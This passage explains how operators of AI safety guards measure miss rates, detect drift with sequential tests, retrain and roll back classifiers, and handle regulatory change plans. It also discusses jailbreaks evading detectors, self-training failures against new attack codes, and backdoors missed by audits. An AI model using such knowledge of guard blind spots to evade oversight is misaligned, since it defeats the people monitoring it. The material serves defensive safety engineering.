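Operators usually watch the flag rate, because the service records it automatically. If a share *u* of requests is unsafe, the miss rate is *m* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the guard flags a share

*u*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *u*)*f*

of all requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is unsafe and the false-alarm rate is 0.05%. With a miss rate of 2%, the guard flags about 598 requests in a million, of which 98 are unsafe. If the miss rate doubles to 4%, it flags about 596. Chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about 24, so nobody would notice the difference.

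An increase in unsafe requests can also hide a much larger loss of detection ability. If unsafe requests double from 100 to 200 while the guard's miss rate rises from 2% to 51%, the guard still catches 98, but the number it misses rises from 2 to 102.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents and warns against reading the guard's block rate as an error rate. Engineers can use a change in the block rate, or a disagreement between two versions of the guard, to choose which examples to look at, but they need examples with known labels to estimate errors.

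### How many cases reviewers would need

Suppose the operator wants to detect a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The usual approximation for the number of labelled unsafe cases is

*n* = [(1.645√(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842√(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Among 390 unsafe cases, a guard with a 2% miss rate would miss about 8 and one with a 4% miss rate about 16. The alarm goes off at about 13.

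These unsafe requests have to include ones the guard let through, so reviewers can't draw them only from flagged requests. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe, a random sample has to contain about 3.9 million requests to yield 390 unsafe ones. Labeling the sample at three minutes per request would take 195,000 hours, or about a year for 100 people. A service with 10 million exchanges a day could collect that many requests in less than ten hours, but labeling them all is impractical.

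### Planted cases, targeted review and appeals

Planted test cases are unsafe prompts that the operator writes or collects and sends through the live system. With them, the operator doesn't have to search for rare events and can get all 390 cases for the test above in an afternoon. They work well for finding a software fault or the effect of a new language model. But they measure the miss rate only on the planted prompts, which won't include a code that attackers invented last week. The cases also become less informative if engineers train the guard on them.

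Targeted review can find new attacks. A second model picks out the most suspicious requests that the guard let through, and people read these first. Turning their findings into a miss rate is difficult. Suppose a million requests include 100 unsafe ones, the guard misses 4 of them, and 3 of those are among the 10,000 requests that the second model finds most suspicious. Reviewers read all 10,000, plus a random 1% of the rest. Each miss in the random sample counts as 100, because reviewers read only 1 in 100 of those requests. Their estimate will be 3 misses 99% of the time and 103 misses the other 1%. It averages 4, which is correct, but it is far too high whenever the sample includes the remaining miss. Without the random sample, reviewers would never learn what the second model overlooks.

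User appeals provide evidence about false alarms, because a wrongly blocked user, such as a pharmacist, knows why they asked. Misses have to be measured separately, because an attacker who got an answer has no reason to complain. Appeals also don't give the false-alarm rate, since some honest users give up without appealing and some attackers appeal.

### Blocked requests leave no outcome

When the chat guard blocks a request, the language model never finishes its answer, so nobody learns whether that answer would have been harmful or what the user would have done with it. Likewise, if the warehouse truck brakes for someone who would have stepped aside, the record shows only that it stopped.

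Operators can confirm harm only from requests the guard has let through. An operator who counts confirmed harm will therefore find some misses but no false alarms, and may assume every block was correct. Reviewers can judge blocked requests by their text, but they may defer to the guard's decision if they know it. Uber therefore gives a stronger model the conversation and the rules without the guard's decision. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the model and the guard disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, since both could be making the same mistake.

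The guard also biases its own later training data. If engineers retrain it only on answered exchanges, the data will lack most of the obvious attacks and all the pharmacists' questions that the old guard wrongly blocked. If they use the old guard's verdicts as labels, those questions will be labeled as attacks.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested retraining a detector on its own outputs. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and 19,650 harmless requests, dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own outputs cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

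Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If the detector recognises 95 out of 100 slightly reworded attacks, the next version learns mostly from correct labels. If it recognises only 5 out of 100 attacks written in a new code, the other 95 enter the training data as harmless, and the next version learns to let them through. Piet and colleagues found that self-training fails on completely new kinds of attack. The drift they measured may also be less than a deployed detector would face, because they reconstructed part of the timeline from votes on a jailbreak-sharing website and assumed that attackers weren't trying to get past this particular detector.

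They also built a method that recovers part of the missing outcome. It separates the trick in a suspicious prompt from the harmful question, attaches the trick to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them. The method missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is worse than the retrained detector, but it caught some new attacks that the detector had missed. An operator could run blocked prompts through the same process without sending anyone the answers. This would show whether the trick works, but not what the user intended.

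### A sequential test for changed behaviour

An operator who repeats an ordinary 5% test every week will probably get a false alarm within a year, because even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A sequential test allows a check after every case without this problem. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapted one to the question of whether a model still behaves like the version that passed its evaluation. The test works as follows:

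1. Send the same prompt to the old version and the current one.
2. Score each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity. Call the scores *b* and *b*′.
3. Pass both scores through a small neural network φ, which has learned from earlier prompts to tell the versions apart.
4. Multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε.
5. Report a change if the total has reached 1/α. Otherwise, train φ on the new scores as well and continue with the next prompt.

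Statisticians call the running total wealth because it behaves like the money of a gambler who keeps betting that the two versions differ. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the operator will ignore. The test measures this difference as the greatest average gap between φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) that any permitted network could produce. If the gap is no more than ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the wealth isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the test runs.

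Richter and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on a change the operator already accepts. Running Llama 3 with different sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses words, produced a difference of 0.0038. A version tuned to refuse less often differed by 0.076, 20 times as much.

Smaller changes take more prompts to detect. If the wealth typically grows by 3% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 100 prompts, but at 0.3% it takes about 1,000. In one experiment, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model after 100 prompts in nearly every run. When fine-tuning had changed a model only slightly, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

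The translation experiment also shows a limitation of the test, which detected a change that was an improvement. The test needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, and Richter and colleagues didn't design it to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that appears only after a secret phrase. Both versions of the guarded model receive the same prompts, so the test can detect a change in the model but not in what attackers send.

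### Later tests

An operator may care less about whether behaviour has changed than about whether the risk has become too high. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses the same betting approach to test whether a model's risk exceeds a set level. A simple version for the chat guard starts with a wealth of 1, doubles it whenever the guard misses an unsafe test case, and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 for every catch. At a miss rate of 2%, the average multiplier is

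0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

so the wealth isn't expected to grow. If the miss rate is 4%, the wealth takes about 380 cases to reach 20. If it is 10%, about 60 are enough.

These figures assume that the miss rate has already risen when the test starts. After 1,000 cases at a miss rate of 2%, the wealth has typically shrunk to about 0.002, and detecting a later rise to 4% takes about 1,200 further cases. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this delay by starting a new bet with every observation and adding up the results:

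*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁)(1 + λ*r*ₜ)

Here *M*ₜ is the total after observation *t*, and λ is the size of the bet. The return *r*ₜ is positive if the new observation shows more of the suspected change than a calibration set from before the change does on average. The method keeps updating its estimate of what has changed, and it needs only one stream of data instead of two versions to compare. Its guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will happen eventually, though the average wait for one is at least 1/α observations. This bound holds exactly only as the calibration set grows without limit, although 30 examples were enough in the experiments. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) also deals with late changes, but it keeps the stricter guarantee of limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

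The team tested its method on an AI scribe, a system that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, using data from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that revised their guesses detected the change sooner than those that looked for a fixed kind of change. According to a description that one of them generated, clinicians were now less likely to restructure drafts or remove unnecessary text. Many of the rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes, so automatically restoring the old model after the alarm would have made the service worse.

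Drift can also affect only some users, such as those who write in a particular language, and an overall average may hide it. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends sequential testing to many data streams at once.

When a new version of a guard is available, the operator needs to know whether it is better or worse. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a procedure that checks this with few human labels. A language model judges every prompt, people label selected ones, and SOLD determines whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. In the paper's tests, the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%. Prompts on which both versions give the same answer need no label. In simulations with 3,000 prompts, SOLD needed 23 to 159 labels when the versions agreed on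 85% of prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when they disagreed on all of them.

SOLD also deals with the problem of the 103 misses. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if a test rarely selects some prompts, its bets have to be smaller, which slows it down. SOLD therefore keeps checking prompts that the judge is confident about if a mistake there would matter a lot. A standard method that focuses on the judge's uncertain cases needed about 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD. But the main simulations used a tolerance of 5 percentage points, which is too wide for a guard with a normal miss rate of 2%, because a doubling to 4% would count as no meaningful change.

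### How Uber updates its guard

Uber's guard checks messages to and from each agent against written lists of what that agent may and may not do. If an agent gains a new function, its list becomes outdated even though the classifier works as before. Engineers then edit the list instead of retraining the classifier.

An update can start with a new function, a new attack, a shift in traffic or an error that reviewers have confirmed. According to Pal and colleagues, these signals trigger an investigation but never change the active lists automatically. Engineers use one set of examples to propose an edit and another to test it. They keep all variants of one attack campaign in the same set, and limit how many examples can come from a single source so that one person can't steer the guard by flooding it with messages. A new list needs human approval and a shadow deployment before it takes effect.

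On a benchmark, one round of edits to the list of permitted tasks cut the miss rate from 9.9% to 4.7%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 3.7%. The edits responded to mistakes on that same benchmark, so the gain may be somewhat overstated, though Pal and colleagues also report a check on held-out examples. Uber's own figures put the false-alarm rate in production below 1% and the miss rate below 2%, but a single figure for each rate can't show whether the guard has improved or worsened since its launch.

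### When to tighten, fall back or retrain

An alarm about changed inputs or scores should prompt an investigation, since the change may be harmless. Leest and colleagues consider false alarms inevitable with automated drift detection and point out that some real changes are temporary. They advise caution with drastic automatic responses, such as taking a working model out of service.

Evidence that the miss rate has risen justifies stronger action, and the scores of the missed cases help engineers choose which action to take. If the scores are just below the threshold, lowering it slightly will catch most of these cases. If they look like the scores of ordinary harmless requests, lowering the threshold enough to catch the attacks would also block a great deal of harmless traffic, so the service needs a fallback until engineers have retrained the guard. Since the guard can't pick out these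 attacks, the fallback has to cover a whole category that the service can recognise, such as all chemistry questions.

A company with a normal miss rate of 2% could apply the test that doubles its wealth at every miss, and use a rule like this one:

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Inputs, scores or flag rate change, with no evidence about misses | Label a sample and leave the guard as it is |
| Wealth reaches 5 | Run more test cases and examine the misses |
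| Wealth reaches 20, and the missed cases score just below the threshold | Tighten the threshold, and retrain if this causes too many false alarms |
| Wealth reaches 20, and the missed cases score like harmless requests | Switch the affected category to the fallback and retrain on the missed cases |
| Someone finds a repeatable attack that could cause severe harm | Switch to the fallback immediately, without waiting for the test |
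| The guard misses planted cases it used to catch, just after an update | Switch to the fallback and look for a software fault before retraining |
| Successful appeals rise, but misses don't | Retrain on the wrongly flagged requests |
| The policy changes | Relabel the test cases, and retrain if the guard now misses too many |

The two wealth levels come from the error guarantee. If the miss rate is still 2%, the wealth has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 5 and at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. A false alarm at 5 takes up some reviewers' time, and one at 20 inconveniences users. Tightening a threshold takes minutes and is easy to reverse, so a company could reasonably do it on weaker evidence than the table requires. Retraining needs more evidence because it can change behaviour that was fine before, and because engineers need labelled examples of what the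 guard missed.

The warehouse operator can similarly lower the trucks' speed limit while engineers find out why the detector is missing people. The lower limit helps if the detector recognises people late, but not if it never recognises them.

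## Retraining, replacing or removing the component

Engineers eventually have to retrain or replace a guard that starts missing attacks or a detector that starts missing people. By then, other parts of the system may rely on the component's old behaviour, and often nobody has recorded these dependencies.

### How other parts come to depend on a guard

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to explain why learned systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. It offers no measurements, but researchers still use its categories. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of such problems and treats several of those described in the 2015 paper as risks to the whole system.

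One of the categories is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned component mixes all its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much weight it gives to the others. Suppose the chat company trains its guard on answers from its current language model, which usually writes dangerous instructions as numbered steps. The guard learns to treat numbered steps about chemistry as a warning sign. The next language model writes the same instructions in ordinary paragraphs, and the guard's scores fall even though the guard hasn't changed. Retraining the guard on the new model's answers may fix this, but it may also change the guard's scores on topics it already handled well.

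Even an improvement can do damage. Combined models often work well because their errors are uncorrelated, so a better model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors match the others' more closely. Take two guards that each miss 10% of unsafe requests independently, so that 1% get past both. Engineers replace one of them with a guard that misses only 6%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the other guard's. The joint miss rate is now

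0.06 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.06 × 0.94 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2%

so about four times as many unsafe requests get past the pair.

A correction cascade begins when a team adjusts a model's output with another model instead of retraining the original. Suppose the guard blocks any question that scores above 0.5, and nurses' questions about doses score 0.7. The hospital team trains a small model that subtracts 0.3 whenever a question mentions a dose. The nurses' questions now score 0.4 and get answered, while a would-be poisoner's question drops from 0.95 to 0.65 and is still blocked. Later, the guard's engineers build a version that separates the two groups better, scoring the nurses' questions at 0.3 and the poisoner's at 0.75. But the hospital team's model still subtracts 0.3, so the poisoner's question scores 0.45 and gets answered.

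The company then has a reason to keep the worse guard. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They recommend training the original model to distinguish the cases itself, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model for the second task.

Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing. Suppose the guard writes its scores to a log that other teams use. The accounts team suspends users who score above 0.9, and the team training the next language model leaves out conversations that score above 0.5. A new guard could be more accurate but put ten times as many users above 0.9. If the company removes the guard, the accounts software may treat a missing score as zero and stop suspending anyone. There is also a feedback loop, because the guard's mistakes affect what the next language model learns, and that model's answers may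 help train the next guard.

Access restrictions and written agreements about how teams may use the scores make these dependencies visible. The company can also keep a frozen copy of the old guard running for the accounts team until that team has tested the new one. The frozen copy becomes outdated, though, and the company has to maintain both versions. Restricting access probably takes the least effort of these measures, but it works best before other teams have started using the scores.

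### Why removing a guard is risky

An engineer can read a written rule before deleting it, but cannot read a trained guard to see what it blocks. The guard's log lists the requests it flagged but does not record which of them another layer would have stopped. The guard may also be the only protection against an attack that nobody has tried for months.

Engineers can test whether a guard is still needed by replaying past requests through a separate copy of the service, where the guard's verdicts are recorded but not enforced. The guard stays on in the live service, because switching it off would expose people to the harm it prevents. Nobody receives the copy's answers, and any actions run in a simulation. Engineers then count the unsafe requests that only this guard would have caught. Sculley and colleagues recommend a similar test for a model's inputs, leaving out one at a time to see which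 ones matter.

Even if the other layers stop all 1,000 unsafe requests in the replay, the true share that only this guard would catch could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That would be three a day in a service that receives 1,000 unsafe requests a day. The replay also leaves out attackers who gave up because of the guard and might come back once it is removed.

Engineers can turn off enforcement on live traffic that they know is harmless, such as requests from the company's own staff. They can then measure how many false alarms and how much delay they would avoid by removing the component, but they learn nothing about misses. In the warehouse, they could disconnect the person detector from the brake while the building is empty. In a separate test, they could use dummies on a track to check whether the laser scanner stops the truck in time without the detector.

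### What four designs require after a change

The work needed after a change depends heavily on how the safety function is built. Chen describes probes as tightly coupled to one language model, unlike standalone classifiers. But Jawad and colleagues point out that a classifier trained for one policy needs relabelled examples and retraining when the policy changes or a new family of attacks appears.

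In a third design, the developer gives a general language model the policy as written instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model made for this purpose, takes the policy as input along with the material it has to judge. In the fourth design, the developer trains the main model itself to refuse dangerous requests.

The tables compare the four designs after two kinds of change. The times are rough estimates that assume the company already has suitable examples and staff.

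| After an upgrade of the main model | Time to restore protection | Evidence to repeat | Exposure meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Days, to collect new activations and retrain | Every test | High if the old probe stays connected to the new model |
| Separate classifier | None if it passes its tests, otherwise days to weeks | Tests on the new model's answers | Moderate, since unfamiliar phrasing may get through |
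| Model given the policy as a prompt | None if it passes its tests, otherwise hours to days | Tests on the new model's answers | Moderate, since unfamiliar phrasing may get through |
| Behaviour trained into the main model | Weeks, as part of building the new model | Every test, including tests of ordinary usefulness | High if the company releases the model too early |

| After a change of policy | Time to restore protection | Evidence to repeat | Exposure meanwhile |
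|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Days, to relabel examples and retrain | Tests on old and new topics | The old policy applies for days |
| Separate classifier | Days to weeks | Tests on old and new topics | The old policy applies for days to weeks |
| Model given the policy as a prompt | Minutes to edit, hours or more to test | The whole test set | The old policy applies for hours |
| Behaviour trained into the main model | Weeks or longer | Every test, including tests of ordinary usefulness | The old policy applies for weeks, unless a guard covers the gap |

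A company decides when to upgrade its own model, so it can avoid the exposure in the first table by keeping the old model in service until the new combination has passed its tests. Close coupling then delays the upgrade, which is a much smaller problem. The company has less control over the timing of policy changes, because a new law or a newly discovered attack may require a response the same day.

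The prompted model is the quickest to change, but it needs more testing than its short editing time suggests. Jawad and colleagues warn that such guards are sensitive to small edits, so a new sentence about nerve agents could affect verdicts on medicines. People also have to relabel the test cases that the new policy affects. If a safety argument rests on something like the 30,000 trials calculated earlier, every new version of any design needs those trials again.

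A prompted guard also depends on the general model that runs it. If another company hosts that model and updates it, the guard's verdicts can change even though its instructions haven't. Running an open model in-house avoids surprise updates.

Safety behaviour trained into the main model is the hardest to restore separately, because restoring it means going back to the whole old model. To respond quickly to a new rule, a designer could add a prompted guard within a day and retrain the main classifier while the guard is in place. This would shorten the time the system runs without enforcing the rule, but the guard would add delay and false alarms, so someone would need to test later whether it can be removed.

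### Retraining Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic did this kind of retraining in the summer of 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its assessments had found that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

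The line between dangerous and useful biology is hard to write down. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A rule against helping people isolate toxins or grow pathogens would also block legitimate medicine.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm.

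Anthropic announced on 7 August that, in its own tests, biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85% across its products. Users should see the difference mainly when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

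The announcement gives no miss rate for either version and no outside measurement of the change. The 85% drop in flags can't show whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests. In an invented example, the old classifier flagged 80,000 of 100,000 biology requests, including all 100 dangerous ones, and the new one flags 11,900 harmless requests plus any dangerous ones it catches. Flags fall by 85% if it catches all 100 dangerous requests and by 85.06% if it catches only 50.

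Misses matter most here because the change loosened the guard, and a miss is much harder to correct than a false alarm. This difference is a good argument for Anthropic's broad launch. It is also a reason to want stronger evidence for loosening the guard than for launching it, but the published evidence is about false alarms.

The launch classifier blocked so much that its logs were a biased guide to where engineers could safely relax it. Anthropic used expert comments and newly written training data, which is a sensible way to reduce that bias, though it depends on the experts and the rules covering what real users ask.

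### How a better average can hide new misses

Chen measured the side effects of retraining the guard for questions about Chinese law. Specialised training nearly eliminated its false alarms on legal questions, but its accuracy on 2,100 general safety questions fell from 60.33% to 56.81%, about 74 more wrong answers. Mixing earlier training material back in raised the general score to between 64% and 65% while keeping accuracy on the legal questions above 99%. This is one preprint about one family of models, but it shows why testing only the problem that prompted the retraining isn't enough.

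A single overall score can hide the damage even when the test covers everything. These are invented results for an old and a new chat guard on the same 1,000 unsafe requests:

| Topic | Cases | Missed by the old guard | Missed by the new guard | Newly missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explosives | 100 | 2 | 17 | 16 |
| Everything else | 900 | 48 | 13 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The new guard lowers the overall miss rate from 5% to 3% but raises the miss rate on explosives from 2% to 17%. An attacker who wants a bomb will concentrate on explosives requests, which get past the new guard more than eight times as often as they got past the old one.

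The difference between the two totals also understates how much has changed. The new guard catches 40 requests that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught. Only 10 get past both, so running the two guards together would cut the miss rate to 1%. The company could do that while its engineers fix the explosives problem, but it would have to pay for two guards and accept the false alarms of both.

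### Releasing a new version

A careful release looks for these new misses before users can find them:

1. Freeze a test set before retraining starts, and keep it away from the people who train the guard.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same cases and list every case that only the new one misses.
3. Run the new version in a shadow deployment, with the old one still making the decisions.
4. Give the new version control of a small share of traffic, then increase the share in stages.
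5. Keep the old version ready to run, along with everything it needs.
6. Decide before the release which results will trigger a rollback, and who can order one.

Forbidding any newly missed case would stop almost all updates, because retraining shifts some borderline verdicts every time. If each case has a 0.5% chance of becoming a new miss, a test set of 1,000 will contain at least one about 99% of the time. A more workable rule is to limit new misses on each topic and require every version to catch a short list of severe attacks. The frozen test set also needs additions as new attacks appear, or it will only show whether the guard can still stop older ones.

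In a shadow deployment, reviewers can start with the exchanges where the old and new guards disagree. But if the old guard stops an answer halfway, the new one never receives the rest. Attackers also can't adapt to the new guard until it starts blocking them.

Staged release is good at catching software faults and large increases in false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, one in 10,000 of them unsafe, and sends 1% of this traffic to the new guard. With a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the guard flags about 60 exchanges a day. If the false-alarm rate doubles, it flags about 110. A rollback trigger set at 85 flags a day would catch the doubling on about 99% of days and would fire by chance about once in two years.

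The same trigger is almost useless for detecting misses, because they barely change the flag rate. The small first stage still limits the damage. If the new guard misses 20% of unsafe requests instead of 2%, it lets through about two extra unsafe requests a day at that stage, compared with 180 at full rollout. But the company needs planted test cases to detect the fault, and it can send them through the new version as soon as it goes live.

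A truck company can use the same order, starting with one warehouse and a reduced speed limit. It should also record which version each truck is running, because a truck that is switched off during a rollback may still have the faulty detector the next morning.

### When rollback fails

Even if attackers and the trucks' speed haven't changed since the release, the old version may no longer work properly because other things it depends on have changed. If the company has shut down its previous language model, a probe built for that model is useless. If the policy has changed, the old guard will enforce the old policy. The accounts team may have adjusted its suspension limit to the new guard's scores, so restoring the old guard could suspend the wrong users.

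Engineers can avoid some of this if they save the guard, its threshold, its instructions and the model it guards as one set, restore them together, and practise doing so. Old software that nobody tests can be dangerous. Sculley and colleagues give the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Running the old guard in shadow for a few weeks after a release keeps it in working order and lets engineers continue comparing the two versions.

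Detection usually takes longer than the rollback itself. If the new guard is in full control and misses 20% of unsafe requests, the system answers 180 extra unsafe requests a day. With weekly planted tests, up to 1,260 could get through before anyone notices, even if restoring the old guard takes five minutes. Daily tests would reduce that to about 180, a much larger gain than any improvement to the rollback software could bring.

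If no compatible old version exists, the company has to use its fallback, which protects people only if it was ready before the release.

### Change plans that regulators approve in advance

In regulated fields, the maker may need the regulator's permission to install a retrained component. This protects against careless updates, but it can leave a product with a known weakness in use while the regulator considers the repair. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this through predetermined change control plans, which a maker submits along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

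FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes and the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and assess their effects. The recommendations aren't binding, but the 2024 edition warns that departing from an authorised plan would generally put the device in breach of federal law, which can lead to seizure or a court order.

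That edition includes a hypothetical example similar to retraining a guard. A hospital monitor uses a learned model to sound an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the retrained model to have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, while the share of real emergencies the monitor detects stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

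Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose the original monitor detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. If the maker could compare each version with the one before, five updates might each lose 2 points and leave a monitor that detects 85%. If every version is compared with the original, none can fall below 93% unless the tests are wrong. A chat company that loosens its guard in stages could adopt the same rule without a regulator requiring it.

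The FDA also asks makers how they will keep the test data hidden from the people retraining the model, and how they will prevent repeated use of the same data from gradually revealing its contents. It asks about subgroups at high risk, what would trigger retraining, and whether the maker has criteria for rolling back an update.

Regulators elsewhere are moving in the same direction. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised its document on predetermined change control plans in August 2026, four years after US law explicitly authorised the FDA to accept such plans. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) limits a plan to changes within the device's original purpose. Makers are expected to set numerical acceptance criteria in advance,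 assess the changes individually and together, and have a way to prevent any change that fails its tests from being installed.

IMDRF also allows for plans that give different hospitals different versions. This could suit a model that has to fit local patients, but it makes rollback harder because there is no longer a single previous version to restore.

The main weakness of these plans is that makers have to describe the changes before they know what will go wrong. A plan can cover retraining on new examples of a known problem, but is much less likely to cover an attack that nobody has thought of. IMDRF expects that revising an authorised plan will usually require authorisation too. A maker can reduce this problem by including a few general protective steps, such as tightening a threshold within set limits, but some repairs will still have to wait for authorisation.

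Devices built on large general-purpose models are harder to fit into a plan, because the maker may not control everything that changes. The FDA published a discussion paper about such devices on 18 August 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October. The paper isn't policy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises it as saying that a device could change through its underlying model, prompts or guardrails, among other parts. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that makers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

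According to Mondaq, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That may work for errors that doctors and patients notice quickly, but it would be a poor choice for a safety component whose misses are rare and hard to see in the device's own records.
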